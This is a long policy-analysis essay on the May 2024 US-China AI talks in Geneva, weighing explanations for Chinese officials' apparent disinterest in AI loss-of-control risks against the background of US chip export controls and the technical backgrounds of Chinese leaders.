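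The Los Angeles Times connects this with earlier negotiations. It says Beijing often wins concessions by claiming to be behind the United States, and cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration, both of which ended in agreements that Washington now thinks disadvantaged American companies. Pretending ignorance could have helped China in Geneva in a similar way, because the Americans could hardly ask officials to make sacrifices to prevent a danger those officials seemed not to recognise.

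Remler concludes more than his evidence supports. The evidence concerns engineers and company leaders in 2026, but the question is what officials knew in May 2024, almost two years before Mythos. It also shows ambition more than fear, and an engineer can envy a rival's model without believing it might escape human control. The remarks he cites count against the claim that China was uninterested in AGI, but they are little help in judging whether its officials understood the risks. Remler may have better evidence that he could not give to a newspaper.

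There is also reason to be wary of American suspicions on this point. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar who analysed the Woodside meeting, told the Los Angeles Times that Americans who work on AI are so convinced of AGI's importance that they cannot believe China is not focused on it too, and wonder whether its talk of applications conceals a secret programme. Sheehan pointed out that leading Chinese AI companies are also short of money. Those that have gone public are worth about $20 billion, compared with nearly $800 billion for OpenAI. A government in this position might focus on practical applications out of necessity and come to believe in that strategy.

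Remler still wants the United States to negotiate with China. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, he and Jacob Stokes argued that military AI was the most tractable subject for the two governments, and that diplomacy could convey firm messages to Beijing without accommodating it. His scepticism about Chinese ignorance is more credible because he does not seem to have an interest in showing that talks are useless, though his preference for military talks gives him some reason to think less of broader ones.

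### An abstract danger and a suspected trap

Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations. One is that Chinese officials were "not as AGI-pilled as the United States is", meaning they were less convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world. They therefore found misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to the way AI was spreading through China. If Sullivan is right, the delegates who called the danger theoretical were sincere.

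This explanation fits both the way China was developing AI and what Chinese participants say in unofficial meetings. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has attended some of these Track II exchanges, reports that Chinese policymakers and industry people still concentrate on existing problems, such as chip restrictions, filing models with regulators and controlling content. The Americans concentrate on catastrophic risks and on future systems that might escape control. Chinese participants have less to gain from pretending in such meetings than in official talks, although they must assume that their government will hear what they said. The article was written after Mythos was announced. If this difference in outlook persisted in 2026, it was probably at least as wide in 2024.

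Sullivan's other explanation is that the Chinese were suspicious. He thinks they "naturally" regard any American initiative that would limit a capability as a trap. Washington had widened its chip controls only seven months before the Geneva meeting. McGuire himself blames Chinese opportunism, but he also offers some of the best evidence of suspicion. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They believe that Soviet concessions to the United States in arms negotiations weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Officials who accept this history would look for a hidden disadvantage in any American proposal on AI, however reasonable it sounded.

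McGuire adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Before then, he writes, nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing substantive. Within nine months of the crisis, the two had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. This explains why Chinese leaders might be less afraid of a global catastrophe. It therefore supports Sullivan's case more than McGuire's own, because leaders who lacked that fear would have no need to conceal it.

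Sullivan's two explanations, doubt about the danger and suspicion of American motives, reinforce each other. A warning that seems far-fetched looks like a pretext when it comes from a rival who has just restricted your supply of chips, and distrust of the rival is a reason not to study the warning closely. More alarming AI systems should weaken the doubt but might not weaken the suspicion, because the Americans could still use a real danger as an excuse to hold China back.

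Sullivan's knowledge of Geneva is less direct than Center's, as none of the accounts places him at the meeting. He dealt with Wang Yi and other senior people, so he is a better witness to Beijing's general attitude to American proposals than to what the delegates said. He also has a policy to defend, having helped to arrange the dialogue, urged the incoming Trump administration to continue it, and argued in Mint for sustained talks at a senior level. His explanations fit that policy because more meetings could reduce unfamiliarity and perhaps mistrust, just as McGuire's explanation fits the pressure he recommends.

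### Who was in the room

Center, Remler and Sullivan all speak as if the Chinese delegates could have discussed loss of control if they had wanted to. The delegates may not have known enough about it, or may not have had permission.

Several writers claim that the wrong people attended the talks. McGuire writes that America sent leading technical experts and China sent diplomats, and Singer draws much the same contrast. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the meeting a mismatch and say the mismatch caused the talks to drift into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs, people familiar with the discussions say some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and general policy officials.

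The repetition makes this claim look better supported than it is. None of these writers says that he was there, and all of them may be relying on the same few American officials. The claim has also become cruder as it has spread. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, another American think tank, says that Beijing sent non-technical representatives of the Foreign Ministry to talks in 2023. Both the date and the description of the delegation are wrong. Judging by the agencies listed in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation was at least as technical as the American one. The list is compatible with the milder complaint that the Chinese delegation leaned towards diplomats.

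The leaders' training does not support the contrast between experts and diplomats either. Tarun Chhabra is a lawyer with degrees from Stanford, Oxford and Harvard Law School, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tarun Chhabra*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) adds that he wrote speeches for a secretary of defence, directed a Brookings project on international order and was a senior fellow at CSET. Published accounts of the meeting give the posts of Center and Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, but not their education. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), for example, identifies Yang only by his post.

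The three men's training therefore can't be fully compared, but there is no evidence that any of them was a scientist or an engineer. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a team of technical experts headed by Chhabra and Center. If that description is right, the experts ranked below the leaders, and neither government named them.

Chhabra could settle some of these questions, but he has given no known public account of the meeting. He now heads national security policy at Anthropic and has spoken mostly about competition with China. In his statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he criticised the Biden administration for not acting decisively or quickly enough to preserve the American lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. If he describes Geneva, readers will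 have to allow for his employer's interest in that lead.

The Chinese delegates may have lacked the authority to discuss loss of control, but this is an inference from their rank, and there is no known testimony that they did. A department head leading officials from five other bodies would normally keep to positions that Beijing had approved beforehand. If he did, his remarks would be evidence of his instructions, but very poor evidence of what he or his colleagues understood about AI.

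Even if Beijing did send the wrong people, the reason is unclear. It may have expected an ordinary diplomatic meeting, since its published account of Woodside did not promise experts. Singer favours a similar explanation, writing that the two sides expected different conversations. But Beijing may also have sent diplomats because it wanted to avoid a technical discussion, as Center's explanation would suggest. MacCarthy and Schonander claim that the mismatch pushed the talks towards trade, but in that case Beijing may have sent those officials because it already intended to talk about trade.

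### What each explanation predicts

These explanations all fit a meeting in which Chinese officials showed little interest in runaway AI and complained about chips, so the participants' memories cannot show which one is right. But the explanations lead to different expectations about what else the Chinese government knew, said and did.

| Explanation | Officials' knowledge | Rules inside China | Leaders' statements | Readiness to sign an agreement |
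|---|---|---|---|---|
| They played for advantage (Center, McGuire) | Officials or their advisers understood the risks by May 2024 | Some precautions against loss of control, unless growth mattered more | More candid warnings to Chinese audiences than to Americans | Willing for a price, or when it costs nothing |
| They found the danger abstract (Sullivan) | They had not met the arguments, or had met them and were unconvinced | Rules on present harms, with little on loss of control | General references to risk, becoming more specific after alarming events | Willing to sign general texts, unwilling to give anything up for limits on frontier AI |
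| They suspected a trap (Sullivan) | Could be high or low | Possibly strict, since China would be writing them itself | Concern about AI risk in China's own initiatives and at the UN, hostility to American terms | Slow even over harmless proposals if they come from Washington |
| They lacked expertise or authority (an inference, without testimony) | Specialists elsewhere in the government knew more than the delegates | More technical understanding than the delegates showed | Senior leaders go further than the delegates did | Progress once leaders or their close aides take charge |

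Remler's doubts mainly concern the column about knowledge. If he is right, there should be Chinese officials, or regular advisers to them, who understood the arguments about loss of control before Geneva. Finding such people would not refute Sullivan's explanation, because they might have understood the arguments and rejected them. Evidence that they had urged their government to act would weaken it more.

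China's domestic rules are a better test of whether its indifference was sincere. A government might hide its fears from a rival, but it would gain little by leaving its own people exposed to a danger it thought was real. Strict rules on loss of control, written before or soon after Geneva, would count against the view that officials found the danger abstract. A lack of such rules would be weaker evidence, since a government can believe in a danger and still put economic growth first.

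How Chinese officials respond to a proposal that would not hurt China can help show whether they are doubtful or suspicious. Officials who suspected a trap would examine even a harmless sentence for a hidden purpose, while those who merely found the subject abstract would have little reason to resist it. The length and difficulty of a negotiation may therefore be as informative as the text it produces.

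The explanations can also be true of different people. A science official might have been worried about frontier AI while the diplomat leading him was suspicious of Washington and the leaders in Beijing were interested mainly in chips. Only evidence from before Geneva, or shortly after it, can show what the Chinese government understood when its delegation met the Americans. A warning from a Chinese leader in 2026 may reflect what he learned from Mythos.

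## The Chinese government's account of the talks

Sullivan thought Chinese officials saw American proposals on AI as a trap. Chinese officials, and scholars at institutions close to the state, have made a similar case themselves, some of them before the Geneva talks. None of their published statements contains the whole argument, but together they amount to this:

1. AI is a means of economic and social development.
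2. Every state has an equal right to develop and use it.
3. The United States restricts China's access to AI while asking China to discuss limits on it.
4. Talks about AI safety may therefore serve to contain China.

The protest in China's summary of the Geneva meeting was a short version of the third premise. The whole argument concerns American motives rather than the dangers of the technology, so an official could accept all of it and still worry that AI might escape human control.

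### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, four weeks before he met Biden at Woodside. The initiative is the fullest official statement of the first two premises. The English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has eleven clauses, about half of which relate to the dispute with Washington.

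The first clause presents AI as a way to increase human wellbeing, promote sustainable development and deal with climate change. The preamble asks countries to give development and security equal emphasis.

Under the second clause, on sovereignty, anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". The Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), also condemns the use of *advantages* in AI technology (*jishu youshi*) for these purposes and requires suppliers to accept the other country's legal jurisdiction. The English version omits both points. Since the United States had the advantage in 2023, Chinese readers could see the clause as a complaint about American power rather than the general principle presented in English.

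The third clause covers the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, which is close to what American officials wanted to discuss. It also says that all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent about military AI.

The fourth clause contains the core of the dispute. It states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and the disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's usual term for sanctions. Although the clause does not name the United States, no other country had restricted China's supply of AI chips so severely. Washington had tightened its controls the day before Xi's announcement, too late to have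 prompted this wording, so the drafters presumably had the 2022 controls in mind.

The fifth clause calls for tests based on levels of risk, and for developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This part of the Initiative is closest to the American agenda for Geneva, but it provides no way for one country to check another's systems. The ninth clause recommends a gradual approach, broad consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices", which would allow any government to refuse a rule it disliked. The eleventh calls for developing countries to have a larger voice, and supports United Nations discussion of an international institution to govern AI.

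The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), delivered on the day of the announcement, lists what Beijing considered the core of the Initiative: equality, opposition to exclusive groups, risk-based testing, the UN and help for developing countries. The remarks omit the Initiative's mention of coercive measures and its sentence about human control, although they do ask for AI to be "controllable". The ministry was presenting a programme for the whole world, and its main subject was neither the dispute over chips nor the loss of control over AI.

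Within a week, China sent the text of the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Its delegation presented the Initiative at Bletchley Park and urged greater representation for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Other governments adopted a testing plan there without China, an arrangement that looked much like the exclusive groups Beijing had just condemned.

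### Development and equal rights

American officials do not deny that AI helps economies grow, but they object to the first premise because armies and police forces use the same chips. Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce Department official, said in 2022 that China was using its supercomputing and AI capabilities to watch its citizens and modernise its military.

Chinese writers discuss the military uses openly. Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism and communication, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations, wrote *A Reshaped World*, a 2023 article on ChatGPT and national security that the Center for Strategic and International Studies later translated. It describes generative AI that identifies targets for drones, advises commanders and spreads propaganda to break an enemy's will to fight. It also mentions that the CIA was considering ChatGPT for espionage, which suggests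 how a Chinese official might answer Kendler: the United States has not given up AI over its military uses, so China should not have to either. This is a good defence of China's right to develop AI, but it does not give the United States a reason to supply the chips.

The second premise has the same weakness, because an equal right to develop a technology does not oblige anyone to sell it. But the United States does more than refuse to sell. Its controls also cover some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which prevents other countries from selling those goods to China.

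Governments also accept unequal rights over some dangerous technologies. The best-known example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which benefits China by recognising it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. Beijing could reply that other countries chose to join that treaty, whereas Washington wrote the chip rules by itself. On this view, if AI is dangerous enough to need unequal rules, countries should negotiate them at the UN.

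China's interest in equality is partly strategic. Huang and Yao recommend sharing AI with developing countries to win "more friends" among them and to break what they call America's "Technological Democratic Alliance". Beijing might emphasise equality for these reasons, but developing countries can have a good claim to AI whatever China's motives are.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI that contained versions of these arguments. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It encouraged governments to promote ways of identifying and reducing risks before and after an AI system's release, affirmed that human rights must be respected throughout a system's life, and called for help for developing countries.

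China led the second, resolution 78/311, in July. It was mainly about capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. It gave the UN a central role and called for an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment. The former vice foreign minister Fu Ying said in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 2025) that more than 140 countries had supported the resolution and that the Assembly had adopted it by consensus.

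Each government supported the other's resolution. China co-sponsored the American one two months before Geneva, which suggests that it did not treat every American initiative on AI as a trap. But both resolutions were non-binding and concerned civilian AI, so China could support the American text without accepting any limit on its frontier models, and the United States could endorse a non-discriminatory business environment while keeping its chip controls. Chinese suspicion of American proposals therefore probably depended on what China would have to give up.

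### What the United States restricted

The third premise depends mainly on two sets of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first set on 7 October 2022 and summarised it in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). These controls required licences for the sale to China of certain advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and items for use in Chinese supercomputers.

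It also tried to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for itself. Suppliers needed licences to equip Chinese factories that made any of these:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they used newer transistor designs that are not flat;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

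The bureau would normally refuse the licence if a Chinese company owned the factory, and would decide case by case if a multinational company owned it. American citizens and companies also needed licences to help certain Chinese factories develop or produce chips, even if they supplied no American goods.

On 17 October 2023, the bureau updated these rules. The 2022 test had measured both a chip's computing power and how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, had responded by designing versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. The new test measured computing power alone, to cover a wider range of chips, and companies had to notify the US government of some sales, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*.

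According to *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023), a guide by the law firm Skadden, the update also added licence requirements for about 40 other countries and rules for companies outside China whose ultimate parent was in China. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, described the changes as closing loopholes and expected further updates "at least annually". The Bureau of Industry and Security also placed 13 Chinese entities involved in designing advanced chips on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The new rules took effect on 17 November, two days after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to talk about AI.

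The order on outbound investment was narrower and took effect more slowly. Biden signed it on 9 August 2023 to control American investment in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. According to the US Treasury Department, the order would prohibit some investments and require notification of others. But Kelley Drye's *White House Issues Executive Order on Outbound Investment Screening* points out that it imposed no immediate restrictions and left the Treasury to write regulations. The final rules came out only in October 2024, so the restrictions were planned but not yet in force when the delegations met in Geneva.

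China is right that the United States restricted its access to AI, but the US government says it was targeting China's military. According to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023), Raimondo said the controls protected technologies with clear implications for national security or human rights. The US Treasury Department (2023) called the investment order "narrowly targeted".

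The design of the chip controls makes this reply less convincing. The controls identify a chip mainly by its performance, and a civilian company that wants to train a chatbot needs much the same chips as a military laboratory. If the two buyers cannot be separated in China, as an American official might argue, the controls must hold back civilian AI as well. Even some Americans described the policy in terms that Beijing would recognise. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), another law firm's guide, called it a "new approach to technology containment" and traced it to a September 2022 speech in which Sullivan said that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain foundational technologies, including advanced chips.

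The second half of the premise, that Washington asked China to discuss limits, has less support. American officials said before Geneva that they wanted to compare views of risk and did not expect an agreement. Chinese officials could still suspect that limits would come later. Days before the meeting, Reuters reported that the Biden administration was planning safeguards to keep the most advanced AI models from China. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, cited the report in its coverage of the talks and presented the plan as a new front in the same campaign.

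### Whether the controls ruled out serious talks

Fu Ying said in Paris in February 2025 that American efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She listed geopolitical interference as a third concern for AI safety, after the risks of AI's use and the risks of its development. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, told Global Times after the Geneva talks that American hardliners would not change their attitude. Neither said that the controls had made talks impossible, and the record does not show that they had.

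Beijing evidently did not regard American chip controls as a reason to stay away from talks on AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after Washington tightened the controls, and two weeks later, at Woodside, it agreed to AI talks with the United States. The controls were still in force when it attended the meeting in Geneva, and they had not been relaxed when Xi joined Biden in November 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the two countries agreed to a new official dialogue on AI in May 2026, by which time chip controls had become the main subject of their negotiations over AI.

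The United States holds that export controls are a separate matter. This position has some merit, because the two governments already had another channel for discussing them. There is also a precedent from the Cold War, when Washington and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating arms treaties with it. MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, and focus on shared technical risks. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Korea Times, argues that dangers to everyone should not be used as leverage in negotiations.

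Some subjects can be kept separate in this way. Two governments could compare methods of testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, or agree whom to call after an accident, without settling anything about chips. Limits on frontier AI are harder to separate from chips, because developers need very large amounts of computing power to train the most capable models. Chip controls already restrict China's access to computing power, and a limit on frontier models might well restrict it further. A Chinese official considering such a limit would have to ask whether it would leave China permanently behind. Fu Ying's complaint is therefore much more persuasive about binding limits than about exchanges of information, which is what the Geneva talks were supposed to be.

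According to Geopolitechs, China saw the Geneva talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, rather like the earlier climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. On this reading, a complaint about chips would have been an ordinary subject for the Chinese but a distraction for the Americans.

American leaders also sometimes link AI safety to competition. In May 2026, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails on AI, but that it was hard to impose them while the United States and China were competing.

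### Safety as containment

The last step of the argument, an inference about motives, is the hardest to prove. The obvious objection is that limits on frontier AI would bind American companies first, since they have the most advanced models. A government that only wanted to hold China back would be unlikely to choose a policy that restrained its own industry more than China's.

The Chinese reply is that the effect of the rules depends on who writes them. A freeze at the present level would preserve the American lead, as would safety tests that American companies helped to design, or an agreement that bound Chinese developers but let American ones regulate themselves. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, told Global Times after the Geneva talks that the United States tends to "weaponize" AI to preserve its advantage. He gave no example of a safety proposal that would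 have done this, and the Americans in Geneva are not known to have made one.

It is hard to tell whether such statements reflect real suspicion or are part of the bargaining that Center described. Global Times publishes in English, and its scholars were probably speaking partly to Americans. Huang and Yao are better evidence because they wrote in a Chinese journal and were recommending policies to their own government. They argue that leadership in AI has become a means of preserving American hegemony, that the leading country will write the rules, and that limits on chip imports will make it hard for others to catch up. They predict "technology cold wars" and a widening gap between countries, and they mainly recommend faster Chinese research and alliances with developing countries.

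The two authors had no part in making policy, so their article cannot show what officials in Geneva thought. But others shared their view. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Rebecca Arcesati and Creemers, comments on the article together with three official or semi-official texts. Arcesati, an analyst at a German institute that studies China, writes that such pessimism became more common in Chinese discussion after Washington began restricting AI chips. If the controls changed what Chinese scholars told one another, the suspicion was probably not just a pose for American negotiators.

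The article also lists six effects of ChatGPT on national security, covering public opinion, data leaks, the balance of power, warfare, crime and unemployment. Loss of control over an AI system is not among them. A scholar with this list in mind could easily believe that American talk of runaway AI was a cover for something else. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes the US-China relationship as a security dilemma, in which each country's advances look threatening to the other. Zeng finds that ChatGPT made the Chinese anxious about both losing the competition and the security of their political system.

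Other Chinese scholars combine suspicion of Washington with concern about the dangers that Americans raise. Fu Ying recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if their countries cooperated. If the countries used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". In her account, rivalry contributes to the danger, so American restrictions are a safety problem as well as a grievance. An American could argue that China's refusal to discuss risk is a safety problem too.

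By May 2026 scholars in Beijing and Shanghai were proposing ways to cooperate. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises several of their proposals. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects, such as exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two countries to assess shared risks, including loss of control over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also proposed discussing loss of control, but she insisted that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules on risk that the United States had defined alone. She warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and scientific exchange.

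Cai's position is the most reasonable version of the Chinese case, because she accepts the danger and objects to one country's control over the remedy. These scholars' views show that suspicion and concern can coexist. But the scholars wrote after Mythos and two more years of unofficial talks, so their views do not show that the delegation in Geneva had both.

State media continued to make the older argument. According to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), the Party's People's Daily published a commentary on 1 June that welcomed cooperation on AI but attached conditions. In a July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and called for human control of AI.

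Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster, was more specific in a post on 30 August, described in Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It demanded that Washington prove, before any substantive talks, that American AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It called the control the United States proposed an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". It also wanted the two countries to decide together what was a genuine security threat and what was merely competition.

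Bloomberg notes that officials often use the account to signal their thinking, though a post before a summit could also be an opening bid. The conditions Bloomberg reports include equal rules but not an end to chip controls. American safety advocates also want such rules for American companies, and Washington could offer them without selling China any chips.

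## What senior Chinese officials knew about AI

Chinese officials could object to American chip controls without knowing how AI works, so evidence of what they knew has to come from their careers, their speeches and the people who briefed them. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology who led China's delegation to Bletchley Park, had the strongest formal qualifications of any official in the country's early AI diplomacy.

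### A computer scientist at MOST

Wu earned his doctorate at Zhejiang University in 1993 and was a joint doctoral student at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Wu Zhaohui*, a profile by TWAS, an academy that promotes science in developing countries. His fields include AI, brain-machine interfaces and "cyborg intelligence", the combination of living brains with computers. He was a chief scientist in a large state research programme and became president of Zhejiang University in March 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's *Wu Zhaohui*. In 2016 an Education Ministry committee named his project on joining brains and computers one of the year's ten leading achievements at Chinese universities, Zhejiang University (2016) reported. There is no sign that any of the three men who led the Geneva talks had comparable training.

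Wu could therefore have followed a technical briefing on loss of control, but his career does not show that he had studied the subject. Linking a brain to a computer poses different problems from predicting how a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will behave after training. The prizes in his profile all date from 2016 or earlier, and by 2023 he had spent eight years running a university and then helping to run a ministry.

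### Wu's speech of June 2023

Wu gave his views on ChatGPT at a conference of AI researchers in Beijing on 9 June 2023. The National Business Daily reported the speech, and CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* presents the Chinese report alongside an English translation.

Wu, a vice-minister at MOST, publicly said that ChatGPT had hastened the era of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and was leading a new industrial revolution. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but Chinese speakers also use it loosely for any general-purpose model, and the newspaper did not report a definition. If Wu meant AGI, he was saying it was approaching eleven months before Chinese delegates in Geneva reportedly dismissed runaway AI as academic. That would support Daniel Remler's doubt that Chinese officials had no interest in AGI.

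His economic predictions were sensible. He expected ChatGPT to disrupt content production, search and advertising, and to change how companies divide work between people and machines. He also said that advantages in computing power, algorithms and data could determine who was able to develop in future, a belief that would give anyone who held it good reason to resent limits on chip sales.

Wu's description of the technology is less accurate. He said ChatGPT combined the theories and methods of AI's three major schools, usually taken to be symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic; connectionism, which uses neural networks; and behaviourism, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. ChatGPT is a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict text and then adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. It relies heavily on neural networks and partly on learning from feedback,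 but very little on explicit rules. Wu also said ChatGPT had the highest level of logical understanding (the milder "excellent" in the translation), although at the time it often failed simple reasoning problems.

Wu expected future AI to combine the perception, learning and reasoning of living things with the storage and computing power of machines, and thought this merger could produce "superintelligence and fusion intelligence". In American debates about AI safety, "superintelligence" means a machine that far exceeds human abilities and might act against human wishes. The English version makes Wu's idea sound stranger by placing it in a "four-dimensional space", but his phrase, *siyuan kongjian*, means a world with four elements: people, physical things, intelligent machines and virtual information. He gave no date for the merger and, as far as the newspaper reported, did not explain how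 it would produce superintelligence. The vision closely resembles his own research programme.

The Americans worried that a machine could turn against its operators. Someone who expects people and machines to merge might also find that danger hard to picture, even if he knows a great deal about computers.

The newspaper's account contains almost nothing about safety. Wu called the new forms of intelligence increasingly disruptive, mentioned "opportunities and challenges", and hoped for international cooperation and healthy development. The account doesn't mention misaligned systems, dangerous capabilities or testing. But a business reporter chose these highlights, and may have had little interest in a passage about risk. At Bletchley in November, Wu called for cooperation against unintended harms from frontier models. He may have learned more over the summer, or he may have tailored his remarks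 to each occasion.

### The ministers and the heads of the Party commissions

Vice-ministers and department heads conducted the talks, but they answered to ministers, who answered to Party leaders. The table lists the most relevant of these people as of the Geneva meeting.

| Official | Post in May 2024 | Training or earlier career | Body on the Geneva list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding Xuexiang | Executive vice-premier; head of the Central Science and Technology Commission | Mechanical engineering; materials research institute | No, but its office, MOST, is |
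| Yin Hejun | Minister of science and technology | Electronics research | Yes |
| Jin Zhuanglong | Minister of industry and information technology | State aerospace company | Yes |
| Zhuang Rongwen | Head of the CAC | Government administration and Party propaganda | Yes |
| Huai Jinpeng | Minister of education | Computer science | No |
| Wu Zhaohui | Vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Computer science and AI | No |

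Both computer scientists in the table worked for bodies that neither government listed as taking part in the Geneva talks. Wu had changed posts by April 2024, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *WU Zhaohui* (2024) gave his new post as equal in rank to a minister's. Huai had once worked at MIIT, which did take part. He became a vice-minister there in 2015, after leading Beihang, an aeronautical university in Beijing, according to The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top*. He left for the Education Ministry before ChatGPT appeared.

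The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) changed ministers in October 2023, about a week before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The outgoing minister, Wang Zhigang, had run a large state-owned defence electronics company. His replacement, Yin Hejun, had been a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Electronics is closer to AI than most branches of engineering are, and both men would have known the mathematics of signals and some computing, but neither was known for work in machine learning.

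Ding studied mechanical engineering and spent more than 15 years at a materials institute in Shanghai. Zheng reported in the South China Morning Post that Neil Thomas, an analyst of Chinese politics at Asia Society, thought this made Ding a good fit for the commission. That judgement was reasonable because Ding's main task was to make China less dependent on foreign technology, and much of that task concerns materials and manufacturing.

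Outsiders also had difficulty finding out that Ding was in charge. State media first identified him as the commission's head in June 2024, about six weeks after the Geneva talks, according to Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, had taken over the Party's cyberspace commission from Xi in 2023, and that too became public only in 2024. American diplomats may have known more than newspapers reported, but any foreign scientist who wanted to persuade the officials above MOST and the CAC would have struggled to find out who they were.

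### Counting scientists among China's leaders

Several studies count the scientists and engineers in the Politburo that took office in October 2022. Their totals range from none to at least six because the studies count different things.

*China's new scientists* (Yu, 2023), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, counted five prominent scientists among the 24 members. Chen Jining was an environmental engineer, Li Ganjie was a nuclear engineer, and Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun had run space programmes. The fifth, Zhang Guoqing, had a degree in electrical engineering but made his career as a manager and chief executive at Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, so "scientist" describes him poorly.

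Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* also found five, but its criteria were training in military engineering, work in the defence industry and a later career in local politics. These excluded Chen and added Liu Guozhong, who had studied artillery engineering and entered politics at 28. The South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party looks to science cadres to help push back* used a looser test, qualifications in science or technology, and found "at least six" by adding Yin Li, a public health specialist, to Yu's list.

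Li Cheng and Zhao Xiuye (2026), in *中央委員會兩院院士數量十年翻倍*, used the strictest criterion. They counted only academicians, who hold a lifetime title from the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. They found none in the Politburo. In the Central Committee, the larger Party body below it, the number rose from 15 in 2012 to 30 by early 2026, about 8 per cent of its more than 350 members. They conclude that academicians now take part in high-level decisions as well as advising on them. But only seven of the 30 were full members, and the rest were alternates, who attend meetings but cannot vote.

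Most of the increase appears to have come well before ChatGPT or the American chip controls. Xinhua put the number of academicians at 25 in 2017 and 29 in 2022, and an earlier version of Li and Zhao's article also gives 29 for 2022. If these counts are comparable, about two-thirds of the increase came between 2012 and 2017. Xi was also not the first leader to promote engineers. MacroPolo (2022) found that the number of technocrats in the Central Committee peaked under Jiang Zemin, Party leader in the 1990s, fell to its lowest in Hu Jintao's second term, and recovered under Xi.

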